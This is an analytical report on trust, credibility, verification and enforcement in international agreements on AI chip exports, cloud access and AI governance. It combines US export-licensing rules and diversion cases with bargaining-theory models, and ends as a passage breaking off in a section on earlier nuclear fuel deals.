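# Trust and credibility in international agreements on AI exports and AI governance

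## What governments offer each other, and what each side fears

In agreements on AI exports and AI governance, one government gives another access to AI technology, or several governments accept common rules for it. Here, "supplier" means the government offering the technology, together with its companies, and "partner" means the government deciding whether to accept. Few of these agreements are treaties. Most combine a memorandum or a leaders' statement with commercial contracts and government permits, and courts can rarely enforce either side's promises. The partner therefore has to trust that the supplier will keep providing the technology on the agreed terms, and the supplier has to trust that the technology will stay with the people it approved.

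### What is on offer

Chips are the scarcest item that governments offer each other. Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together in a data centre, and the computing power they supply is usually called compute. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the processors that foreign buyers want, though factories in Taiwan make them. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judged that only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities, because controls on chipmaking tools had held Chinese output below what China needed at home. A supplier has the most control over chips before they are shipped, because the host country has physical possession of them once they are in a data centre in Riyadh or Johor.

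Partners can also rent compute through the cloud instead of buying hardware. By Carnegie's count, Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for 59 percent of the world's capacity in very large data centres. Chinese providers in Southeast Asia charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Whoever operates a data centre decides who can log in and can revoke access within minutes, wherever the building is.

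Access to models takes two forms. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can refuse a customer, and its government can order it to stop service, as the US Commerce Department did for two American models in June 2026. The other form is the open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. Its maker cannot switch off a copy that somebody already holds. In 2025 most of the best Chinese models were open-weight and nearly all comparable American ones were closed, which gave developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba something to offer buyers who feared losing access, although those buyers still needed hardware to run the models.

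Governments also offer each other governance arrangements, such as shared safety standards, joint testing of models, and promises to report accidents or align export rules. Each government controls its own regulators and testing bodies, but a tester can examine a closed model only if the company that built it grants access. Suppliers increasingly sell rules and hardware together. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* covers the order that set up the American AI Exports Program. It describes "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and lists spreading American standards and governance models as one purpose of selling them. The packages must comply with export controls, so a partner can win a place in the promotion scheme and still need a licence.

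### How an export licence works

An export licence is a supplier government's permission to send a controlled item or service abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. A company's application names the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS reviewers weigh these along with the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. Approval can carry conditions. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on selling certain chips to China, capped volumes and required sellers to check customers and guard against unauthorised remote use.

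The export licence normally belongs to the exporting company. A foreign government may have a president's assurance that the chips will come, but Nvidia or a server maker holds the legal permission to ship them. Under BIS's regulation *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, every licence is subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice", and officials may stop a shipment already on its way. When it amended that regulation, BIS (2011) explained that it may revoke a licence even when nobody has broken a rule, if the United States later acquires an interest, including a foreign policy interest, in preventing the export. According to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, the same applies to licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let some exporters ship without applying for a licence.

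US export rules also continue to apply to US-origin items "wherever located", according to BIS's *Reexports and exports from abroad*. A Malaysian company that wants to sell its American chips to a buyer in Vietnam, or even to another company in Malaysia, may need a US licence. The rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can count as controlled. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued on 31 May keeps a licence requirement on advanced chips for any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even when the chips are shipped elsewhere.

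That left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing a border. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close it, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone shipping advanced chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those same countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision at which it works. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it. The rule counts data centres that share resources as one system, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work across sites. It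 also applies to later transfers within a country, including a change of use after the original export, and to holders who had no part in the original sale.

Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A government can use this kind of threat to influence how exported chips are used. It cannot easily retrieve the chips, but the operator will want the next generation, along with spare parts and software, and the supplier can refuse to provide them.

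### Cut-off and diversion

The partner's main fear is that the supplier government will withdraw technology or access that hospitals, ministries or companies already depend on. A change of terms partway through can do nearly as much harm. American policy has given partners reason to plan for both. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The US government formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, in the same document that imposed the new data-centre controls. In between, data centres operated under assurances like the one in the May 2026 guidance, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) examined for clients. Under that guidance, "bona fide operators" need not stop using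 the chips they have "until further notice from BIS", but it neither defines a bona fide operator nor gives a date.

Partners often say the remedy they want is AI sovereignty, the ability to run the AI they depend on without another government's permission. Very few countries have it, and many of the others hedge by accepting one supplier's offer while keeping an alternative available in case the first fails.

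Suppliers, for their part, fear diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone the supplier has not approved, or keeps the chips but lets such a person use them. A Carnegie Endowment article from the weeks after the November 2024 US election, based on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts, described other dangers that worry American security officials. A host state with physical access to a data centre could steal model weights, let Chinese spies steal them, or even seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. How much weight officials give these dangers depends a good deal on how soon they expect AI to transform military and economic power. The article found that some Americans wanted to keep the technology among close allies, while others wanted to spread it quickly, before Chinese rivals could fill the market. A middle group wanted to use it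 as leverage in negotiations. Their approach leads to conditionality, where access depends on something the partner does, such as investing in the United States, tightening security or removing Chinese equipment.

Many measures that ease one side's fear increase the other's. Carnegie's 2025 essay recommends exporting cloud access partly because the United States can limit or restrict it "as needed". An official in Washington would see that as a safeguard, but it is the same cut-off that an official in Jakarta fears. Chips in a locally owned data centre, or an open-weight model on a government's own machines, give the partner something it can keep but leave the supplier less able to stop misuse.

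The same tension appears in the November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exemption. This is a sensible way to limit diversion, since an American company is easier to watch and punish. But it also makes chips easier to get for an American-owned data centre in Malaysia than for a Malaysian-owned one, which leaves Malaysia more dependent on companies that Washington can command. The Commerce Department put the rule into force without prior notice and invited comments afterwards.

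Each side's fears can also reinforce the other's. A partner worried about being cut off keeps a Chinese supplier in reserve. The Chinese equipment makes American officials worry more about leakage, so they add conditions or delay licences, which gives the partner more reason to hedge. Some measures avoid this cycle. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce responded to the rule by promising closer scrutiny of data centres. A partner gives up little independence when its own officials carry out inspections, and the inspections reassure American officials to the extent that they trust the inspectors.

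### Trust, credibility, verification, enforcement

A promise or threat is credible to the extent that the other side expects it to be carried out. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions and reliability that goes beyond what the agreement can check or enforce. A government can easily have one without the other. It may think poorly of American intentions and still find a supply promise credible, because Nvidia wants the revenue and the US government wants the market share. An ally that trusts the United States may still doubt the same promise, because US regulations allow export licences to be revoked.

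Verification and enforcement reduce the need for trust in an agreement. Verification is how one party checks that another is complying, and enforcement covers what happens to a party that breaks the agreement and who carries that out. The case behind the November rule involves both. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region; it denies wrongdoing. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary and, according to Ang, found unused server racks with the processors missing. The raid was a form of verification, but it came after the alleged diversion. The finding suggests that the chips were never installed there, but it does not establish where they went or what penalty anyone will face. Singapore's government responded by calling the country "a trusted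 international business hub", but the supplier had by then decided to rely on licences rather than trust.

Unlike diversion, a cut-off is easy to detect, because the partner knows as soon as the service stops or the shipment fails to arrive. But a promise not to cut off supply usually lacks enforcement. The American regulations penalise companies that divert chips, but they don't require the United States to compensate a foreign government that was counting on a licence it revokes.

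### The main actors

In Washington, the Commerce Department holds the licensing power and the State Department conducts much of the diplomacy around it, but neither necessarily makes the final decision. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had drafted and directed it. A partner with an assurance from one department may therefore find another rewriting the terms. The Chinese government backs its exporters with state loans that carry few explicit conditions, though Carnegie notes that they may carry implicit ones about foreign policy. Chinese firms such as Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek supply the equipment, cloud services and models.

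The Gulf states, chiefly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have used their money and energy to strike large chip deals with the United States. The European Union sets rules that foreign AI companies must follow in its market, but its members depend heavily on American cloud services and chips. Middle powers such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia can bargain but cannot build all of the technology alone, and both the American-led Pax Silica group and a Chinese-led cooperation organisation want them as members. Chip makers want the widest market their government will allow. AI labs, which build the leading models, want foreign capital, electricity and protection against theft of their model weights.

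### The evidence and its common weakness

Theories of bargaining explain what should make a promise believable, but officials may not reason that way. Earlier deals over nuclear fuel and 5G networks show how partners reacted when suppliers kept or broke their word, though those technologies differ from AI in important ways. Surveys can measure whom people trust, but they mostly sample the public and seldom the ministers who sign agreements. The texts of agreements record promises but not whether anyone believed them. Technical tests and compliance records are evidence of whether cheating would be detected, and the June 2026 suspension is a rare example of an actual withdrawal. The choices governments have made since 2025 come closest to showing what they believe, although price and scarcity also affect those choices.

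All of this evidence is indirect, because negotiators rarely publish what they privately think of the other side. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that he would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would refuse any condition that barred Chinese or other firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. He said Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. He may have been frankly admitting weakness, appealing to voters or bargaining, and he could have said the same thing whether he trusted Washington a great deal or hardly at all.

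Supplier governments are no more open. The US Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) and other reports. The figure became public in November 2026 because a House of Representatives committee released the licence records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted that it was unclear how many of the chips had arrived. Until the records were released, a Malaysian official hearing American warnings about chips leaking to China had no official count of how many the Commerce Department was licensing for direct sale to Chinese buyers.

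## Theory: when a promise between governments can be believed

Since courts can rarely enforce a supply promise, a government has to judge before signing whether the supplier will still want to keep it in five years. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises since the 1950s. Most focused on wars and alliances, so their conclusions need some adjusting to apply to chips and cloud access.

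### How a government can bind itself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller suspects he would pay more, so simply insisting on $16,000 is not convincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe his refusal to pay more.

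A promise is easier to believe when the recipient can enforce it. Schelling points out that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, helps it borrow money, because lenders can take it to court if it doesn't repay. American export rules give foreign buyers no comparable way to enforce the US government's promises, which makes it harder for American officials to convince Indonesia that it can count on ten years of supply.

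Schelling saw that the seller could defeat his device by finding the outsider and paying him a modest sum to call off the bet. A supply guarantee from the supplier's own export bank would have the same flaw, because the government that wanted to cut supply would also control the bank that had to pay. A guarantor with its own reputation for never renegotiating would be more convincing. So would a statute, because other governments know that a president can't change one alone.

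Schelling spent five years in aid and military negotiations, where he saw his ideas at work all the time, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. He advised that terms should refer to things both sides can observe, even if these are only a rough substitute for what they care about. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had never fixed the base amounts, so no country could tell whether it had been rewarded or penalized, and the plan was hard to believe. A government that is promised faster chip licences in return for tighter security has the same difficulty unless it knows how long the licences would otherwise have taken.

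Whether governments bind themselves like this is disputed. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from the main crises of the Cold War that they avoid it because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. A mistaken chip sale does far less harm than a mistaken war, so supplier governments could commit themselves more readily on chip exports. But the American revocation rules suggest that they still prefer to be able to withdraw.

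### Why a good deal can fall apart later

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but one would have reason to break the deal later and the other knows this. The problem can arise even when both governments understand each other's motives perfectly.

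In Fearon's simplest illustration, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, and repeated dealings don't help because whoever is shot can't retaliate. An American official who expects AI to decide the military balance within a few years may see chip diversion in much the same way. An official who expects slower change can treat a smuggled shipment as a loss and punish the buyer next time.

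The commitment problem that matters more for long supply deals comes from power that shifts. Suppose government A will be stronger next year than it is today and cannot promise not to use that strength. Let *p*₁ be its chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance from next year on, let δ be how much government B values next year relative to this one, and let *c* be B's cost of fighting. Fearon shows that B attacks now if

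δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

If *p*₁ = 0.3, *p*₂ = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and *c* = 2, with everything in dispute worth 1 per year, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. B expects 5 from fighting, but would get only 1.9 if A conceded everything this year and then pressed its advantage. Other divisions would leave both sides better off than a war, but A cannot guarantee them. Powell (2006) argued that large and rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems Fearon describes. By that reasoning, a government takes less risk by moving its ministries onto a foreign cloud over ten years than by moving them all in one year.

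Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, had described a commercial version in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mine opens, the host government needs the foreign company's money and skill, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or nationalise it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Companies keep their bargaining power longer when the host still needs something from them, such as new technology.

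In AI deals, both sides spend money they cannot easily recover. An American company that builds a data centre in the Gulf is exposed as the mining company was, but chips age within a few years, and a host that seized them would soon want replacements. The host has also sunk money into power lines and into training staff on one vendor's software. After a few years, the side that needs the next delivery more has the weaker bargaining position.

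### A buyer's choice: rely, hedge or refuse

A small example shows how much doubt a buyer can live with. The deal is worth 100 to the buyer if supply continues. Its best alternative, perhaps older chips from another country, is worth 70. If the buyer signs and the supplier later cuts it off, the buyer is left with 10, because by then it has built everything around the lost technology. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off. Signing without any fallback is worth, on average,

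100(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 100 − 90*p*.

This is at least 70 when 90*p* ≤ 30, so the buyer should sign if *p* is no more than 1/3.

Now let the buyer keep a fallback, such as a second supplier or an open-weight model on its own machines. The fallback costs 5 whether or not the buyer ever needs it, and it raises the cut-off outcome from 10 to 60. Signing with the fallback is worth

100(1 − *p*) + 60*p* − 5 = 95 − 40*p*.

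Hedging beats relying on the supplier alone when 95 − 40*p* > 100 − 90*p*, which simplifies to 50*p* > 5, or *p* > 0.10. It is at least as good as the alternative when 40*p* ≤ 25, or *p* ≤ 0.625. Hedging is therefore the best choice when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.625.

| Chance of a cut-off | Rely on the supplier | Sign and hedge | Take the alternative | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.5 | 93 | 70 | Rely |
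| 0.20 | 82 | 87 | 70 | Hedge |
| 0.50 | 55 | 75 | 70 | Hedge |
| 0.70 | 37 | 67 | 70 | Refuse |

In this example, hedging often makes the sale possible, though suppliers tend to see it as disloyalty. A buyer that puts the chance of a cut-off at one in two will sign only if it has a fallback. A supplier that insists the buyer give up its Chinese equipment therefore loses the customer.

The fallback also protects the buyer against worse terms. Without it, a buyer would accept new conditions that made it almost 90 worse off, because walking away would leave it with 10. With the fallback, it would walk away once new conditions made it more than 40 worse off. This is Vernon's problem from the buyer's side, since a supplier could do a lot of damage by worsening the terms without ever cutting anyone off.

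### Signals that cost something

The buyer can't estimate *p* from assurances alone, because a supplier that planned to exploit it would give the same ones. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by spending money up front that it won't get back, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. In his model, this penalty is mostly political and comes from voters' anger at a leader who backs down in public.

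In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, despite a greater risk of war, and they never bluff with either signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible when a single action both ties hands and sinks costs, as mobilisation does. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start and can partly recover by following through. In his experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. A data centre that an American company builds abroad resembles a reducible cost, because the company earns the money back only if service continues.

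The company pays for the data centre, but the government decides whether to cut off the service. If the Commerce Department stopped the service, Microsoft would lose its investment. The department would lose nothing directly, though Microsoft might object. A signal from Microsoft is therefore good evidence of what the company intends but weaker evidence of what the US government will do.

A bond from the supplier government would be more direct. Suppose the supplier gains 20 from a deal and deposits a sum with a neutral bank, which it forfeits if it cuts the buyer off. A reliable supplier would forfeit the bond with a chance of 0.05, because even a reliable government may face a war or a real emergency. An unreliable one would forfeit it with a chance of 0.5. Each will post a bond *B* only if the expected loss is no more than the gain:

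- Reliable supplier: 0.05 × *B* ≤ 20, so *B* ≤ 400.
- Unreliable supplier: 0.5 × *B* ≤ 20, so *B* ≤ 40.

A bond above 40 and no higher than 400 therefore separates reliable suppliers from unreliable ones. With a bond of 100, a reliable supplier expects to gain 15, while an unreliable one expects to lose 30 and declines the deal.

This matters to the buyer even if it never receives any of the money. If the buyer thinks the supplier is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, its estimate of *p* is 0.275, halfway between 0.05 and 0.5, and its best choice is to hedge, which is worth 84. Once the supplier has posted a bond of 100, *p* falls to 0.05, and the buyer can drop the fallback and expect 95.5.

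A bond may tempt the buyer to provoke a cut-off. If the bank pays the forfeited 100 to the buyer, a cut-off leaves the buyer with 110, more than it gets when the deal goes well. A bond also fails to separate reliable suppliers from unreliable ones if the unreliable ones have much more to gain. An unreliable government that valued the leverage from the deal at 200 would post any bond up to 400, just as a reliable one would.

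### Trust and reassurance

Governments can also learn about each other by cooperating on something small before something large. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out when this succeeds. He defines trust as one side's estimate of the chance that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Reassurance works when trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

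Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile player prefers exploitation, getting 2 if it exploits the other and 1 if both cooperate. In a single round, a benign player should cooperate if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other is benign.

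Kydd adds an earlier round with different stakes, for example half those of the later round. A hostile player may pretend to be friendly in the early round in order to cheat in the later one. By pretending, it gives up an amount equal to the early stakes. It later gains twice the later stakes, but only if the other player is benign and has been deceived. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected gain is two-thirds of the later stakes, so a hostile player does better by pretending whenever the early stakes are smaller than that. A benign player will risk cooperating until the early stakes reach about twice the later ones. Cooperation in the early round therefore shows that a player is benign when the early stakes are between two-thirds of the later stakes and about twice the later stakes.

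Schelling recommended small preparatory bargains to build a habit of trust, but Kydd's result suggests that they can be too small. A buyer that handles a first shipment of 200 chips properly has given very little evidence that it can be trusted, because a buyer planning to divert 20,000 later would do the same.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. When the early stakes were a fifth of the later ones, fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals came from benign players, so a signal was weak evidence that its sender was benign. When the early stakes were double the later ones, nearly 85 percent came from benign players, though fewer players risked sending one. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the later round when the early stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd had predicted.

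But they did so far less often than his theory implies. In theory, even very suspicious players can always reassure each other by choosing the right stakes. When the students believed there was only a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, 60 to 80 percent of the benign pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. Ministers have advisers and more time than students in a laboratory, but they also have more to lose, and it is not obvious they would do better. If they behave at all similarly, a careful first deal will help less between governments that are already suspicious of each other, though they need it most.

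### Does a government's record matter?

A supplier's reputation could serve the same purpose as a bond, because cheating one partner puts its deals with others at risk. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony*, his 1984 book on cooperation, that international institutions strengthen this effect. They define what counts as a breach and supply information about who has committed one. They also bring many bargains into one forum, so that a government that cheats on one has more to lose. He borrowed part of the argument from the economics of used cars, where buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad ones distrust them all, and some deals that would benefit both sides never happen.

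The political scientist John Mearsheimer objected that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that strong states build institutions out of self-interest too, and would hardly bother if institutions had no effect. For AI exports the point is still rather hypothetical, since no institution maintains a shared record of which suppliers have kept their promises.

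Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press questioned whether governments judge each other by past conduct at all. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer studied crises before the First World War and argued that leaders attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they like to circumstances. A partner that thinks this way will put ten years of punctual deliveries down to Nvidia's desire for revenue, but a single cut-off down to the American character.

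Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which examined records of how leaders assessed their opponents before the Second World War and in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The leaders looked mainly at the opponent's current power and what it had at stake. Although Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet forces grew. On this view, a partner deciding whether to buy American chips should give little weight to how Washington treated other countries and ask what Washington would gain from a cut-off now.

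Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied to Press in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using records of military disputes between many countries over a long period, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges later. They also argued that studying only crises, as Press did, misses much of the effect of reputation, because countries with strong reputations get into fewer crises.

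That exchange concerns threats of force. A government's past record seems to matter more to a buyer of chips, who wants to know whether that government will honour a commercial promise. Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), studied three centuries of lending to governments. New borrowers paid higher interest rates, which fell as they built up a history of repayment, and lenders judged a default in hard times less harshly than one in good times. A chip deal is more like a loan than a nuclear crisis, but investors can spread their money over many borrowers, while a government choosing its AI supplier may have only two to choose from.

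Press's argument still applies where circumstances differ. If the United States cut off a country that had sent chips to China, a country with no such trade could reasonably leave its estimate of *p* unchanged.

### Chokepoints and the temptation to use them

Present incentives depend partly on who controls what. An older school, associated with Keohane and Joseph Nye, held that trade makes countries depend on each other, so coercion hurts both sides. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that many global networks have instead grown lopsided. New users join the service that already has the most users, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and a rival has to persuade many users to switch at once.

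A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The United States could also collect information through the internet, but it had no legal means of ordering companies to disconnect another country.

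The United States can control who gets AI chips through its export licensing. American cloud companies can also see who is using their servers, which helps to catch diversion but gives a foreign ministry good reason to worry about the files it keeps there. These powers don't extend to an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded or, on Farrell and Newman's account, to commodities with many sellers and no shared network.

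A supplier that can cut a country off may not want to. If it uses a chokepoint often, its customers start investing in ways around it, which gives a far-sighted supplier a reason for restraint. But a new network takes years to build, and a president may be content to leave the consequences to a successor. In a later book chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman wrote that they had not foreseen how dramatically the trend would speed up. They listed the Trump administration's eagerness to use coercion where it could as one of the causes.

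### When the partner will comply

The supplier has a similar sum to do about diversion. Suppose the partner, or a company it is supposed to police, would gain 20 by passing chips on. Someone has to detect the breach, someone has to act on it, and the penalty has to hurt. The partner complies if

detection × enforcement × penalty ≥ gain from diversion.

If the penalty is 100 and there is an even chance that the supplier will act on what it finds, the condition becomes chance of detection × 0.5 × 100 ≥ 20, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.4.

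The terms multiply, so a weakness in one can cancel strength in another. If the supplier acts on only one breach in five, detection has to be certain. If it acts on fewer, even perfect verification will not be enough. Enforcement may well be the weakest term when the partner is important. A supplier that needs a country's investment, energy or military bases will hesitate to impose the full penalty, and the partner can anticipate this.

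When a large threat is hard to believe, Schelling advised breaking it into many small ones. His example was a foreign aid donor, whose threats soon become believable if it cuts a little aid after each misuse of funds instead of threatening to end the whole programme. A chip exporter following this advice would delay the next delivery by a month after a failed inspection and keep a full cut-off for the worst cases. The partner would lose less each time but have more reason to expect the loss.

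### What the models leave out

The theory so far treats a government as one person with steady aims, but the government that signs an agreement may be gone in four years, and its successor may drop its rules, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A buyer's estimate of *p* therefore has to include the chance that the present government loses an election, which its signals can do little about. It's also unclear whether a reputation belongs to the country or to its president.

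Domestic politics can make a government more or less likely to keep its promise. A company with foreign customers will lobby against a cut-off, while legislators may demand one and government departments may disagree. Punishment by voters for a broken promise, which matters so much in Fearon's model, is probably weak here. Few American voters would punish a president for withholding chips from Malaysia, and some would approve.

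Unequal power changes the payoffs. The buyer in the example has an alternative worth 70. If that alternative were worth 30, the buyer would sign without a fallback at any *p* up to 0.78, and its signature would be very weak evidence that it trusted the supplier. Anwar Ibrahim's remark that Malaysia had no other choice fits this case, whatever his private view of Washington.

The buyer's calculation also treats *p*, the chance of a cut-off, as fixed, but hedging may itself anger the supplier and raise it. At *p* = 0.20, hedging is worth 87 and relying on the supplier is worth 82. If keeping a Chinese fallback raises the chance of a cut-off to 0.40, hedging is worth only 79. The buyer does better to hedge only if the chance of a cut-off stays below 0.325 when it does so. A supplier can therefore discourage hedging by making it known that customers who hedge will lose their supply first. But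 it would then be giving customers a new reason to doubt it while asking them to rely on it completely.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

These theories are useful only if evidence could show them to be wrong. Several of their implications are specific enough to check against earlier deals on nuclear fuel and 5G, surveys, agreement texts, and actual cut-offs.

- **Binding terms should be worth paying for.** If Schelling is right, partners will accept a higher price or stricter security in return for compensation or limits on revocation. If they treat a binding promise and a discretionary one as equals, the wording matters less than he thought. Reiter would expect suppliers to refuse such terms even when partners offer to pay for them.
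- **Hedging should come before refusal.** As fear of a cut-off grows, partners should add a second supplier before they give up the first. If they move straight from full reliance to refusal when a cheap fallback is available, the buyer's example is wrong about how they choose.
- **Terms should get worse for whichever side is more stuck.** This follows from Vernon and from Fearon's account of shifting power. Renegotiations that regularly favoured the more dependent side would count against both.
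- **A cut-off should worry bystanders.** If reputation works as Keohane and Tomz describe, countries that had no part in a quarrel will still start looking for alternatives. Press would expect a reaction only from countries in a similar position to the one cut off, and Mercer would expect later good behaviour to repair little of the damage.
- **First deals of moderate size should lead to more cooperation than very small ones.** If tiny pilot projects do just as well at opening the way to large agreements, Kydd's mechanism is not what builds trust between these governments.
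- **Inspections without penalties should change little.** If diversion falls sharply where detection improves but nobody is ever punished, partners care about something the compliance sum leaves out, such as embarrassment.
- **Leaving a hub should be slow.** Farrell and Newman's theory would be in trouble if several countries replaced American chips and cloud services within a year or two of a cut-off, at little extra cost.

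## Earlier technology deals: nuclear fuel and 5G networks

Governments traded sensitive technology for promises long before AI chips, and two of those deals are documented well enough to compare with the theory. The United States supplied nuclear reactors and fuel in return for inspections, then stopped supplying a partner that depended on it. In the dispute over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, the United States asked other governments to reject the Chinese supplier Huawei because of what Huawei might do in future.

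### Access in return for inspection

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The programme that followed took its name, Atoms for Peace, from his speech. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow exports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. Participating countries received reactors, fuel and training in return for promising to use them only for peaceful purposes and to let inspectors check.

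The United States makes these bargains through "123 agreements", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025), the United States must conclude one before it exports reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, and Congress reviews each agreement. Since 1978 the law has also required most of them to let the United States demand its material back if the partner tests a nuclear explosive. Each shipment still needs an export licence, so a partner with a valid agreement can still receive nothing.

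The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. The plant operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and its government reports the totals to the agency. Inspectors visit to count fuel assemblies, weigh and sample material, and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a first bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material would matter. Inspectors' powers are limited. India's 2008 agreement, reproduced in Chellaney's *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (2008), bars them from operating a plant or directing its staff and requires the agency to keep visits to the minimum needed for effective checking.

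Safeguards can cover a single nuclear power station or every peaceful nuclear site in a country (full-scope safeguards). The United States and India agreed in 1963 to safeguards on a single station, but in 1978 Congress insisted on full-scope safeguards.

### Thirty years of fuel for Tarapur

Tarapur is a nuclear power station on the coast north of Mumbai. India could have had French reactors without safeguards, but it chose American ones because they came with a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. In the 1963 agreement, the United States promised all the enriched uranium the two reactors would need over their estimated thirty-year life. India promised to accept safeguards on the fuel and not to reprocess the spent fuel (which would extract its plutonium) without American consent. It also promised to use only American fuel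 at Tarapur, so it could not protect itself against a supply cutoff by using other suppliers as well.

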